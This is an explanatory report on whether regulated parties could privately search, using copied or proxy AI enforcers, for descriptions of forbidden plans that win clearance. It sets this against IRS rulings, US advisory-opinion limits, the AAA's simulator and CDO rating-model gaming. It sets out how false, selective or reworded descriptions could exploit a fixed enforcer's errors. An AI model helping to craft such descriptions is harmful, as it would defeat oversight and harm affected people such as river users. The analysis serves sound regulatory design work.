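# Testing descriptions of planned conduct against an AI enforcer before filing them

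## What it means to search for a winning description

An AI enforcer is an AI system that reads a written account of what a person or firm plans to do and decides whether a standing rule allows it. If the party writing the account can run the same system privately, it can try many versions and file only one that the system has already approved. Lawyers and computer scientists have studied related problems for years, under names such as "gaming" and "strategic classification", but an AI enforcer with the final say over regulated conduct is still largely a proposal. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to become "producers and enforcers of law" but leaves the timing open. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) starts with a model that only checks whether a judge's reasoning plausibly follows from precedent. It treats a model that decides cases itself as a possible last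 stage, which society might decline in order to keep human judges. Systems already in use, such as the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, are narrower than an AI enforcer, so most of the evidence has to come from related systems.

### What the enforcer reads

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a conclusion about where the content falls under the policy, together with its reasoning. The operator writes the policy in ordinary prose and can revise it without retraining the model. OpenAI built the model for content moderation, such as classifying posts about cheating on a video-game forum, and says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better. The same system would be a rough version of an AI enforcer if the policy were a regulation and the content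 were a firm's account of a planned discharge. The firm's account is the *description*, and a ruling that the regulation allows the described conduct is a *clearance*.

The swap does change the evidence available. A moderation model can read the conduct it judges, because the post is the conduct, but an enforcer that rules on plans can read only what the party chose to write about conduct that has not happened yet.

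### Why anyone would want a fixed enforcer

A *fixed enforcer* is one whose model and instructions do not change between a party's tests and its filing. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most ambitious case for fixing one. It examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could keep an institution's values in force indefinitely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) restates the argument using the example of a single dominant world power. That power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it, and gives it the means to do so. It stores copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) in several places, so that no single loss destroys it. As the working AGIs learn and their weights shift, the power reloads the original to check that they still hold to their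 original goals. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them directly, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret the Constitution. Two countries could bind themselves by treaty in a similar way, if each could verify that the other's military and law-enforcement AIs were loyal to the treaty.

Much of the AI enforcer's durability comes from an authority's ability to keep its weights in several vaults and reload them a century later, but somebody could also copy those weights. The scheme depends on the enforcer being copyable, though a regulated party may not be able to get the weights.

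A fixed enforcer is also useful for a more mundane reason, which is that commercial models change while people are relying on them. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, then repeated the test a year later. By then, providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the route Facchini had used. The fourth, a dated snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, but it showed a significantly different pattern of bias on byte-identical prompts. Its premium for elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and its premium for French names had disappeared. The change in the overall pattern passes the strictest statistical test, though no single shift does. A repeat run five weeks later found no detectable change, so run-to-run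 noise seems an unlikely explanation.

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, saw something similar when models applied rules with nested exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 failed seven of their 68 scenarios about spacecraft certification, and it failed all 70 trials when they ran each of those seven ten more times. By April, most of those failures had disappeared, though the model's name hadn't changed. Simpson and colleagues sell a deterministic rule engine, so they have a stake in calling model accuracy a moving boundary, but the point doesn't depend on their product. Even though the change was an improvement, two applicants with identical facts could have received opposite rulings a month apart.

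*Living constitutions* (2026) argues for public participation in writing and revising AI constitutions. It accepts that a constitution that is too fluid loses its function, and settles on a hybrid in which basic commitments stay relatively fixed while operating provisions remain open to revision. This compromise makes less difference to the testing of descriptions than one might expect, because the enforcer only has to stay the same from the day a party runs its tests to the day it files. A rulebook that officials revise every year leaves plenty of time for that.

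Keeping the model constant would not be enough to keep its rulings constant. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the choice of interpretive strategy can substantially alter what a model does even when the rule and the scenario stay the same. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) gives an example in which a Claude model judges a scenario against a whole ruleset and finds no violations, even though the scenario appears to break a rule on regulated advice. A fixed enforcer therefore needs fixed instructions and surrounding rules as well as fixed weights, and anyone who wants to reproduce it at home would need to match all three.

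### Testing a plan in private

Suppose a rule forbids discharges "likely to cause significant harm" to a river, and a metal-plating firm plans to release rinse water containing copper in August, when the river is low. The copper would probably kill most of the young trout for two kilometres downstream, so the rule, correctly applied, forbids the release. Suppose too that the enforcer wrongly clears 2% of all the truthful ways to word this plan. A *winning description* is any description that obtains a clearance. A *false clearance* is a clearance of conduct that the rule, correctly applied, forbids.

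The 2% is a share of the wordings of one plan, not a share of plans. Suppose a regulator tests the enforcer on a thousand forbidden plans, each worded once, and it clears 20. This measures how often an unprepared party slips through. But the score would be the same whether the enforcer clears only those 20 plans, in any wording, or clears a small share of the wordings of every plan. The difference matters to a party that can search, because in the second case it could find a wording that gets any of the thousand plans cleared.

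If the firm picks one truthful wording without testing it, its chance of a clearance is one in fifty. *Query access*, the ability to submit descriptions and see the answers, improves that chance. An authority may openly grant some query access, as tax offices do when they give advance rulings on planned transactions. The firm may also be able to test descriptions without the authority, using either a *copy*, which is the enforcer's own model running on the firm's machines, or a *proxy*, which is a different model that the firm uses to predict the enforcer's rulings. A firm could easily get a copy if the enforcer used a model like gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released under a licence that lets anyone download and run it. *Offline search* means trying descriptions on a copy or a proxy, out of the authority's sight, until one wins.

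If a fixed enforcer always answers the same text in the same way, the winning 2% is a set of texts that win every time the firm submits them. Simpson and colleagues recorded 70 failures out of 70, which shows how consistently an unchanged model can repeat a mistake, although in their tests the mistakes went against the applicant. The plating firm has to find just one text in the winning set, once, but a proxy only lets it guess which texts those are.

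### Four kinds of winning description

Searches can turn up winning descriptions of quite different sorts, and it would be a mistake to condemn or excuse them together.

| Description | What the plating firm files |
| --- | --- |
| False | Half the true copper concentration |
| True but selective | The true concentration and the river's average yearly flow, with no mention of low water in August |
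| True and complete, but reworded | Every relevant fact, with the dead trout as "reduced juvenile density along a two-kilometre reach" |
| True of a changed plan | An accurate account of a new plan, in which the firm strips out the copper first |

*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as a purposeful change that moves an algorithm's estimate without changing what the algorithm is meant to estimate. Strapping a fitness tracker to a dog to improve a health score is gaming, but taking up regular exercise is not, even if the score was the only motive.

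By that test, the false description is gaming, and plainly an abuse. The enforcer may have made no mistake, since a discharge at half the strength might well be lawful, but nobody intends to make the discharge it cleared. Lying to regulators is not new, but search shows the firm the smallest lie that will work. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) argues that false reporting is a limited threat to most automated decisions, because decision makers can rely on verified or third-party data. That argument is weaker here because, although a third party can measure the river, nobody has records of a discharge that has not happened. The paper's example of an uninformative signal is an employee who promises to work very hard if promoted, and a firm's account of its own intentions is uncomfortably similar unless somebody later checks the actual discharge.

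Every description leaves things out, so omitting facts can't be an offence in itself. An omission matters if the missing fact would have changed a correct ruling, as low water in August would. A one-sided account does less damage in a courtroom, where an opponent can supply what the other side omitted, but the enforcer in this example gets information only from the firm. A well-designed enforcer would presumably refuse to rule until it had the flow for the month of the discharge, but a firm that has searched offline already knows which gaps the enforcer overlooks.

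The 2% describes rewording, which is the hard case. If a plan is lawful and the enforcer refuses it over an unlucky phrase, a firm that rewords the description until it gets the right answer harms nobody. Cofone and Strandburg count strategic behaviour as socially beneficial when it corrects an algorithm's error. Wrongful refusals are not rare. They made up all the failures that Simpson and colleagues observed in their March baseline, and when the team rewrote the prompt to fix the seven in the spacecraft scenarios, wrongful refusals fell to four but 20 wrongful approvals appeared. When the rule forbids the plan, rewording exploits an error instead of correcting one, and the description alone does not show which is happening. Competent officials would also disagree about some plans because of words like "likely" and "significant", and for those plans, arguing that a harm is not significant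 is ordinary advocacy. The river example stipulates that its plan is not one of these, so the 2% are errors and not defensible opinions.

The firm may also change the plan itself. If it learns from its copy that the enforcer objects to the copper, and so removes the copper, the river is better off and the rule has achieved its purpose. Strategic classification, the branch of machine learning that studies people who adapt to a known decision rule, began by treating all such adaptation as cosmetic. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Let *x* be a party's original features, *x′* its features after it adapts, *f* the decision and *y* the correct answer. The classical approach judges the party by its original features, counting an error whenever *f(x′)* ≠ *y(x)*, whereas the newer one counts an error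 whenever *f(x′)* ≠ *y(x′)*, so clearing a firm that has really cleaned up is correct. In the simplest version of the model, with a single feature, the best threshold under the newer count is never stricter than the best one under the classical count, and may be more lenient. An authority that treats every adaptation as a trick therefore risks rejecting firms that have made the changes it wanted.

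The model also shows why parties may not choose the honest route. A party changes whichever feature raises the score most for its cost. If each unit of feature *j* adds *w_j* to the score and costs *α_j*, and a clearance is worth *β* to the party, then the largest shortfall it can profitably make up is *β* times the highest *w_j/α_j*. Changing the phrasing costs almost nothing compared with copper filters, so if the enforcer's ruling also depends on phrasing, phrasing will usually offer the better ratio, and the shortfall worth making up becomes very large. Shrivastava and colleagues do not discuss phrasing. Presumably it can move a ruling only so far, but how far is an empirical question.

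Changing the plan can itself be a way to game the enforcer. Bambauer and Zarsky give the example of a person who buys carrots to improve a health score but never eats them. Similarly, the plating firm might send the same copper through two smaller pipes. Its description of the new plan would be true, but the trout would still die. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) models agents who can make genuine improvements or game the system, facing a classifier that observes only what they report. The enforcer also sees only a report, and has to determine from the text whether the second pipe makes any difference to the river.

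### New leverage, or cheaper legal advice?

Much of this looks like what lawyers already do. A firm pays one to guess how an official will read a plan, choose the words, and say what would have to change for the plan to pass. If a copy of the enforcer merely does the same job for less money, it might even reduce inequality a little. Bambauer and Zarsky observe that wealthier and better-educated people are generally better able to game a system, because gaming takes information, time and money.

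A lawyer's prediction of how an official will rule can be wrong, while a faithful copy of a fixed enforcer gives the same ruling the enforcer would. Lawyers have also never been able to test five thousand drafts on a judge in private and file the one the judge liked. Human assessors differ from one another, and the same assessor can decide differently on another day. Bambauer and Zarsky think machines are easier to game systematically because they are more rigid and consistent. People who want a fixed enforcer are asking for those same qualities.

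The two views predict different results when a firm's plan is one the rule forbids. Suppose a competent lawyer writes one honest description of the plan, while a search program tries thousands on a copy of the enforcer and files one that the copy clears. If the search wins clearance no more often than the lawyer, or wins mainly by changing the plan so that it does less harm, it is cheaper legal advice. If it regularly wins clearance for the unchanged plan using only true statements, it gives the firm leverage that no lawyer could have provided.

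## What judges and officials let parties ask in advance

Some officials will say how they would rule on a plan before anyone carries it out, and tax offices do so most formally. In the United States, a taxpayer planning a transaction can ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for a *letter ruling*, a written decision on how tax law applies to that taxpayer's facts. Federal judges refuse to give such advice. The limits that the IRS and federal judges have set are a baseline for measuring what a copy of an AI enforcer would add.

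### One plan at a time

The current rules for letter rulings are in Rev. Proc. 2026-1, published in the first 2026 issue of the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025). Under section 6.12, the IRS will not rule on "alternative plans of proposed transactions or on hypothetical situations". A company therefore can't submit four versions of a merger and go ahead with whichever one the IRS rules on favourably. Many of the neighbouring refusals contain the word "ordinarily", which leaves room for exceptions, but section 6.12 does not contain it.

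Under section 6.03, the IRS ordinarily won't rule on only part of an integrated transaction, meaning a set of steps that belong together. This rule probably hinders a search as much as the ban on alternatives does. If the plating firm from the river example could ask separately about the copper, the volume of rinse water and the month of the release, it would soon know which of them was the problem and could put all its effort into rewording that one. It would learn much less from a single refusal of the whole plan.

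The same section makes it harder to ask through someone else. The IRS ordinarily won't tell a trade association how the law applies to its members, or rule for a person whose tax position doesn't depend on the answer. A field director also won't issue a determination letter (a narrower kind of ruling) to a taxpayer who has put a similar question to the national office, so the taxpayer can't get answers from both and choose the more favorable one.

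The IRS gives no reason for refusing alternative plans, but elsewhere in section 6 it mentions "resource constraints" and "sound tax administration", so the limit may have a lot to do with officials' time. It would therefore be a mistake to read these rules as a whole as a deliberate defence against searching for a winning description. An AI enforcer that answers in seconds would remove the need to save officials' time, and an authority that wanted to keep the limit would have to defend it on other grounds.

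### What a request must contain

A request for a ruling must include a complete statement of the facts, the business reasons for the transaction, and true copies of the contracts. The taxpayer must also sign a declaration, under penalties of perjury, that to the best of their knowledge the request "contains all the relevant facts". Their lawyer can't sign it for them. For a company, the signer must be an officer who knows the facts personally and whose job involves more than obtaining rulings.

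These requirements address false and selective descriptions much more than rewording. If the plating firm had to file under them, it couldn't leave out the low water in August without risking a false declaration. But the IRS even allows a "two-part" request, in which the taxpayer adds a summary of the facts it considers controlling to the complete statement. The office can accept the summary and base its ruling on it, or rule on the complete statement instead. A party may therefore choose its words as long as the official can compare them with a fuller account.

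Section 7.01(5) requires a taxpayer to say whether the IRS has already ruled on the same or a similar issue for the taxpayer or a related party, and whether any such request is pending or being submitted at the same time. The taxpayer must also report earlier requests that ended without a ruling, including those its representatives submitted, and any preliminary meeting on the subject. For each one, it must give the dates and "other details" of what happened, so a taxpayer that withdrew a request last year can't present this year's as its first.

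The IRS's standard fee for a letter ruling is $43,700. Taxpayers with a gross income under $400,000 pay $3,450, and those with between $400,000 and $10 million pay $9,775. The IRS estimates that applicants spend an average of 80 hours a year on the paperwork. If the IRS were willing to read 5,000 drafts, the standard fees would total $218.5 million.

### Hints, withdrawals and preliminary meetings

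Despite its ban on alternative plans, the IRS gives taxpayers feedback before it rules. Within 21 days of receiving a request, an official contacts the taxpayer and, when possible, says whether they will recommend a favourable ruling. If a favourable ruling looks unlikely, the official says whether minor changes to the transaction would help, though not how to redesign it. Near the end of the process, the office tells the taxpayer its conclusion orally. If the conclusion is adverse, the taxpayer has ten days to withdraw the request before the office issues the ruling.

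This is a form of guided search, in which a party uses earlier answers to choose its next attempt. A taxpayer can file, learn what the objection is, withdraw, change the plan and file again. But when a taxpayer withdraws, the IRS keeps the correspondence. It also generally sends a memorandum to the officials who would examine the taxpayer's return, unless the taxpayer states in writing that it is abandoning the transaction or the IRS office had not yet formed an adverse opinion.

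A taxpayer can also ask for a conference before filing a request, which is about as close as the IRS comes to a practice run. The taxpayer must give its name and intend to file, and the office usually asks for a draft or another detailed written statement first. Nothing officials say at the conference binds the IRS, and the request may later go to a different branch from the one that held the conference.

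The hints parties receive mostly concern the transaction and the documents. An official who says that a different share structure would pass is asking for a different deal, which is usually what the law is meant to achieve. A copy of an AI enforcer would respond just as readily if the parties changed only the wording of their description.

### What changed in May 2026

The rule against ruling on part of a transaction has proved quite flexible. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-21* (2026) lets a company ask about one "significant issue" in certain corporate transactions, such as spin-offs and reorganizations, without getting a ruling on the whole transaction. The change applies to requests sent after May 5, 2026. An issue qualifies only if it is a specific question of law, is necessary to some element of the tax treatment, and does not already have an answer that is essentially free from doubt.

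This makes it easier to ask about one piece of a transaction at a time, and a single request can raise any number of significant issues. But the company must still describe the whole transaction and state what it believes the tax consequences of the rest are. The IRS also reserves the right to rule on any other aspect, including adversely, so a question about one step can bring an unwelcome ruling on another. Testing a description on a private copy of an AI enforcer doesn't carry that risk. The IRS still bars requests about alternative plans and hypothetical situations. The law firm Proskauer's *Back in Business* (2026) welcomes the programme but notes that opportunities for rulings remain limited.

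Over 25 years, the IRS has repeatedly changed how much of a transaction it will rule on. In 2001, for many of these deals, it would rule on a significant issue only as part of a ruling on the entire transaction. In 2013 it began ruling only on the significant issues. It stopped issuing those limited rulings in 2024, then resumed them after taxpayers and their advisers complained about how long rulings took. An authority that adjusts its limits to manage its workload could presumably be persuaded to adjust them for an AI enforcer too.

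### Why federal judges won't advise

In July 1793, with France at war with Britain and Spain, George Washington's administration wanted to know what American neutrality allowed. Secretary of State Thomas Jefferson sent the Supreme Court 29 questions, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law. In his letter, reprinted in The Founders' Constitution under *Article 3, Section 2, Clause 1*, he called them "abstract questions which have already occurred, or may soon occur". He first asked whether the justices could properly answer them at all.

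In their reply of August 8, Jay, Wilson and their colleagues declined to answer the questions. They wrote that the separation between the three departments of government and their own position as "Judges of a court in the last Resort" were strong arguments against deciding them "extrajudicially". They added that the Constitution let the president ask for opinions only from the heads of executive departments. According to the National Archives' *Letter from the Justices of the Supreme Court to President George Washington*, this effectively set the precedent that the Court does not give advisory opinions.

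Modern courts give a different reason for refusing. FindLaw's *What Are Advisory Opinions?* traces the refusal to Article III of the Constitution, which the Supreme Court reads as confining federal judges to actual cases and controversies. UMKC School of Law's *Constitutional Limitations on the Judicial Power* attributes that reasoning to Chief Justice Jay's reply, but neither "case" nor "controversy" appears in the letter. The justices of 1793 were worried about the role of a court whose decisions are final, and a judge who has already given advice may find it hard to rule the other way later. The case-or-controversy rule ensures that there is a plaintiff with a real injury and, normally, an opponent to contest the facts. Both concerns matter for a copy of an AI enforcer, which would reveal how the final decision-maker will rule, with no opponent and possibly no real plan.

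Some judges have given legal advice in advance. Jay advised Washington on legal questions before 1793, and several state constitutions of the period let the governor or the legislature ask the state's highest court for an opinion. Many state supreme courts still give such opinions. But the right that Chicago-Kent describes belonged to governors and legislatures, so a metal-plating firm could not have used it.

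A private party that wants a judge's answer before it acts can sue for a *declaratory judgment*, a ruling on the parties' rights that need not order anyone to do anything. The Declaratory Judgment Act of 1934 lets federal courts issue one "in a case of actual controversy". In *MedImmune v. Genentech* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company could keep paying royalties under a patent licence while it sued for a declaration that the patent was invalid, without first having to break the licence and risk damages.

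If the plating firm faced a credible threat of enforcement, it might be able to sue the regulator in the same way before discharging anything. But the regulator would bring its own experts on trout. The declaration would also have the force of a final judgment, so a firm that lost could not reword the complaint and try again. The Act also excludes most federal tax disputes, so a taxpayer with a planned transaction usually has to go to the IRS.

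### Shopping, rehearsal and prediction

One way parties still get some of the benefits of search is to ask several advisers. A company that wants a legal opinion in favour of a doubtful deal can consult three law firms and rely on the one that approves. Legal privilege usually keeps the other two answers private, much as failed attempts stay private in an offline search. US securities regulators were worried enough about companies choosing auditors this way that they required disclosure. A listed company that changes its auditor must report certain pre-hiring consultations with the new one about how to account for a particular transaction.

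A company that shops for a favourable legal opinion gets it from someone who doesn't decide the case. The opinion letter may protect the company from some penalties, but a court can still reject the letter's reasoning. Shopping around also tends to select the most optimistic lawyer, which is a poor way to predict how a judge will rule.

A party can sometimes choose the judge instead. In 2021, more than a fifth of all new American patent suits went to one federal judge in Waco, Texas, because plaintiffs liked how he handled them and filing in Waco almost guaranteed they would get him. The following year, the district's chief judge ordered new patent cases filed there to be randomly divided among a dozen judges. Plaintiffs had gained leverage by choosing their judge, but each had to choose before learning how he would rule on its case.

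The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also limit how often a plaintiff can drop a suit and refile it. A plaintiff may do this once, if it drops the suit before the defendant answers. If it drops the same claim this way a second time, the claim counts as lost on the merits.

Georgetown University's Supreme Court Institute holds practice hearings for advocates in nearly every Supreme Court case, with experienced lawyers playing the justices. Advocates can find out which of their answers are unconvincing and prepare better ones. However, the written briefs are normally finished by then, and the lawyers playing the justices are only guessing what the real justices will ask.

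*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim, Martin and colleagues, 2004) compared a statistical computer model with a group of legal experts in predicting the outcomes of cases from the Court's 2002 term before the justices decided them. The model got 75% of the outcomes right and the experts 59%. It used six general features of each case, such as the court it came from and the kind of party that was appealing. It did not use the wording of the briefs, so its forecasts could help a client decide whether to continue but not what to write.

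That limit is specific to the 2004 model. A language model given a judge's past opinions can respond to the wording of a new argument, so it would be an imperfect proxy for that judge.

### The French ban on profiling judges

A French law of March 23, 2019 on reforming the justice system makes it a crime to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices, "real or supposed". An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, contains this wording and cites the penal-code articles that punish a breach with up to five years in prison. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban that same month, partly because profiling could put pressure on judges and lead to strategies for choosing a court.

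The ban concerns named people and allows predictions about how French courts in general treat a type of claim, so it is narrower than some foreign reports have suggested. The textbook *Les institutions judiciaires* describes using algorithms to analyse judgments and predict outcomes as possible but regulated. More judgments are also becoming available for such analysis, because France is publishing all its court decisions free of charge under laws of 2016 and 2019. The Assemblée nationale expects this process to end in late 2027.

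Article 10 of a 2026 criminal-justice bill would have gone further by removing the names of judges and clerks from published decisions altogether. The aim was to prevent profiling with generative AI, according to an explanatory note in the Assemblée nationale. Without the names, profilers would have had much less information to work with, and there would have been less need to catch them.

In June the Assembly adopted amendments deleting article 10. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement N° 26*, defended open court data as a matter of general interest, and Houlié (2026), in *Amendement N° 6*, argued that removing the names would make decisions harder to understand and weaken the analysis of case law. The deletion left the 2019 ban in place. But the Senate had kept the article for judges and clerks, so the vote settled only the Assembly's position.

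The French experience suggests that a ban is harder to enforce against private use than against publication. A firm that privately asks a model how a named judge would react to a draft leaves much less evidence than a statistician who publishes a ranking of named judges.

### How a copy compares

The table compares a lawsuit in a US federal court, an IRS letter ruling, and a copy of a fixed AI enforcer. The last column describes a proposed system.

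| | Federal judge | IRS ruling office | Copied model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of tries | Usually one per dispute | One actual plan at a time; no alternatives or hypotheticals | As many as the party can afford to run |
| Cost per try | A filing fee, then lawyers and months of litigation | Usually $43,700, or less for smaller taxpayers, plus the paperwork | The computing time for one answer |
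| Identity | Named party, normally facing an opponent | Named taxpayer, who signs under penalties of perjury | None needed |
| Record | Usually a public court file | The office keeps the file and the public can read an edited ruling | Only what the party chooses to keep |
| Memory of earlier attempts | A final judgment normally blocks a second suit | The taxpayer must disclose earlier and withdrawn requests | None, unless the party keeps its own notes |
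| Does the answer bind? | Yes, subject to appeal | Ordinarily, for that taxpayer and on accurate facts; the IRS can revoke it | No, but a fixed enforcer should give the same answer to the same text |

The copy's answers don't bind any official, which helps a party searching for an acceptable description as long as the answers are accurate, even though it makes the copy look weakest in the bottom row. An unfavourable answer has no consequences, and the party can turn a favourable one into a binding clearance by filing the same text. An IRS conference is also non-binding, but the officials there remember which taxpayer asked.

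If leverage means any advance knowledge of how a decision maker will rule, parties have had it for centuries. Some officials provide it themselves. The IRS, for example, tells taxpayers which small changes would help and lets them withdraw before it rules against them. Litigants have also chosen favourable judges, and well-funded ones have long been able to buy rehearsals and forecasts.

The claim does hold when a party can privately and repeatedly test the same plan, in different words, on the decision maker itself. Neither institution in the table offers such tests, and a party can't buy quite the same thing from a lawyer or a statistician. A party with only a proxy is more like a lawyer who has watched the same judge for years.

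## How a party gets a copy or a proxy

So far, this report has assumed that the plating firm has a copy of the enforcer. In practice, the authority might offer a simulator, the model's developer might publish the weights, or an employee might leak them. A firm with none of these can still train a model to imitate the enforcer, or give the rule to an ordinary commercial model and ask it to predict the ruling.

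### A simulator from the institution that decides

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private arbitration in the United States, has announced something close to a rehearsal with its own AI system. In November 2025 it launched the AI Arbitrator, which drafts awards (arbitrators' decisions) in two-party disputes that need no live witnesses. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) reports that the Association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. The system started with construction cases, and the Association's *AI Arbitrator* page now also lists commercial ones. Both parties must agree to use it. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) gives a limit of $25,000 per claim, but the Association's own rules contain no such limit.

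In an arbitration under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant pays $2,500, and each side files its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarizes the filings, the parties correct the summaries, and the AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and only the human can issue the award. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft.

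Predicting the AI's draft is more useful if the human arbitrator usually leaves it unchanged. The rules normally allow five business days between the end of the parties' feedback and the award, and the $2,500 must cover both the arbitrator's pay and the American Arbitration Association's fees. The Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human responsible for catching the AI's mistakes, but Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* notes that the Association had published no firm guidance on how deeply arbitrators should review a case.

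In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator, which applies "the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator" for a single party. The party uploads both sides' materials, checks the issues the AI identifies, and receives an analysis of each issue and a nonbinding simulated decision. No human arbitrator reviews the output, according to the association's *Resolution Simulator Overview*. The tool covers documents-only commercial and construction cases, but not international disputes or disputes between healthcare payers and providers. Law firms expected it in June, but the association's *Resolution Simulator* page gives August as the launch month.

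The simulator shows the AI's issue-by-issue analysis, which parties to a real case don't see. Its users therefore learn more about the AI's reasoning than those parties do. This helps with a guided search, because users can see which argument to work on next.

The simulator's page and the American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* (2026) overview give no price, no limit on the number of runs, and no rules about later use, such as whether a party that has rehearsed a dispute must tell its opponent before taking it to the AI Arbitrator. The Association sells the tool through demonstrations, so the customer contract may contain such terms. Under the Association's arbitration rules, parties who agree to a nonbinding advisory award from a human arbitrator also agree not to use it as evidence elsewhere, but that procedure needs both parties, and the rule does not mention the simulator.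 The IRS, by contrast, requires taxpayers to disclose their earlier requests.

The Association openly offers the simulator for rehearsal. It lists "testing strategies" among the uses and says that parties can run the tool before, during or outside a binding arbitration. The law firm Dechert suggests using it to "trial-run" a dispute package. To make submissions easy for an AI to read, Dechert recommends clear headings, logically ordered exhibits and concise statements, which a human arbitrator would also appreciate. None of this is evidence of abuse. A party that finds out its case is weak may settle, which saves everyone money.

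The simulator is also a less reliable guide to a ruling than a copy of a fixed enforcer would be. Before a case starts, its user has to guess what the opponent will file, and in the real case the opponent can reply and a human can overrule the AI. The Association also keeps updating the AI Arbitrator, whose release notes have reached version 1.6, so a rehearsal may not predict an award made months later. A regulator's enforcer might have no opponent and no human reviewer, and if it also stayed fixed, an official simulator would effectively be a copy. But the regulator could record every run, which it can't do when a firm has the weights.

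### Published and leaked weights

If an authority builds its enforcer on an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, every regulated firm can already download most of a copy. If it builds on a closed model, the weights may still leak. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them on a public forum. In early 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Storing an enforcer's weights in several vaults would increase the number of people who could leak them.

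Besides the weights, the firm needs the rule and the instructions. An authority that believes in open government will probably publish the rule and may publish the instructions too. If it also publishes past rulings with the descriptions that led to them, the firm can check its copy by running those descriptions through it and comparing the answers. Even one mismatch would show that something is missing, while a few hundred matches would be good evidence that the copy is faithful, though mostly for the sort of description people ordinarily file.

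Regulators have considered this problem for ordinary software. The Federal Reserve, for instance, long kept important details of its stress-test models from the banks. Credit-rating agencies, by contrast, gave out their models before 2008.

### The rating agencies' software

A credit-rating agency grades bonds by how likely they are to default, with triple-A as the top grade, and the seller usually pays for the grade. In the mid-2000s, much of the agencies' growth came from *collateralized debt obligations* (CDOs). The arranger of a CDO, typically an investment bank, pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, so the top one can be much safer than the average asset in the pool. Many investors could buy only highly rated securities, and arrangers usually turned 70–85% of a structured deal into triple-A tranches, according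 to Benmelech and Dlugosz in *The Credit Rating Crisis*.

Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated these deals with a program called the CDO Evaluator, which simulated how a pool of assets would perform. Richard Gugliada, who had run S&P's CDO group, told Senate investigators that the simulations relied on assumptions instead of historical data. The most important assumptions were about correlation, or how likely the assets were to default together. An arranger with the program could enter a pool, see its score, replace some of the assets and try again.

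Morgenson and Story (2010) reported in *Rating Agency Data Aided Wall Street in Mortgage Deals* that rating agencies released their models to make the process less secretive, so that a weak rating would not surprise issuers. They also reported, citing former agency employees, that banks started with the rating they wanted and worked backward to a deal that would get it. Some banks had hired the people who designed the models.

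The arrangers changed the deal as well as its wording, as the plating firm did with its two smaller pipes. A model may rate mortgages in different states as less likely to default together than mortgages on one street. An arranger can then improve a pool's score by spreading it across the country. This gives the buyers some real protection against a local slump, but much less against a national fall in house prices, which is what happened.

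Moody's, S&P's main rival, downgraded 36,346 structured-finance tranches in 2007 and 2008, and nearly a third of them had been rated triple-A. CDOs backed by other asset-backed securities did especially badly. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, residential mortgage and home-equity securities made up 70% of the average pool, and about three quarters of the mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006. These CDOs accounted for 42% of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide.

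Official investigators found many problems with the ratings, but they did not measure how much arrangers' testing of deals on the agencies' models contributed. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, examined three agencies, and the SEC announced that it had found shortcomings at all of them. The staff's *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations* (2008) says that the arranger of such a deal often designs it, and so has more freedom than the seller of an ordinary bond to adjust the structure to get a desired rating. According to the report, this may aggravate the agencies' conflicts of interest, as may their small number of customers, since only 22 arrangers were behind the 642 subprime mortgage deals in the staff's sample.

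The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* concludes that from 2004 to 2007, Moody's and S&P used models with inadequate data for predicting how high-risk mortgages would perform. It also blames competition for market share, pressure from the banks and a shortage of staff. Any of these could have produced bad ratings even if no bank had seen the software.

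The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee released internal S&P emails that show how arrangers behaved when the model changed. One from February 2006 concerns a deal that an arranger was already marketing when S&P circulated new test assumptions. The arranger was happy to comply if the deal passed, but would "ask for an exception if we fail". In another, from that May, an S&P employee passes on a banker's argument for waiving the only run that a deal had failed. These arrangers clearly knew how their deals scored, but in both cases they sought to deal with a failure by persuading an analyst rather than by finding a better input.

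Statistical studies have the same difficulty separating the two. *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) covers 3,912 tranches of CDOs backed by corporate loans, and the deals have strikingly uniform structures. One would expect this uniformity if arrangers were all designing to the same test, or if investors all wanted the same product, and Benmelech and Dlugosz attribute much of it to investor demand. They also argue that an error in a rating model would have compounded across the many deals that issuers structured with it, but they describe their evidence about the models as anecdotal.

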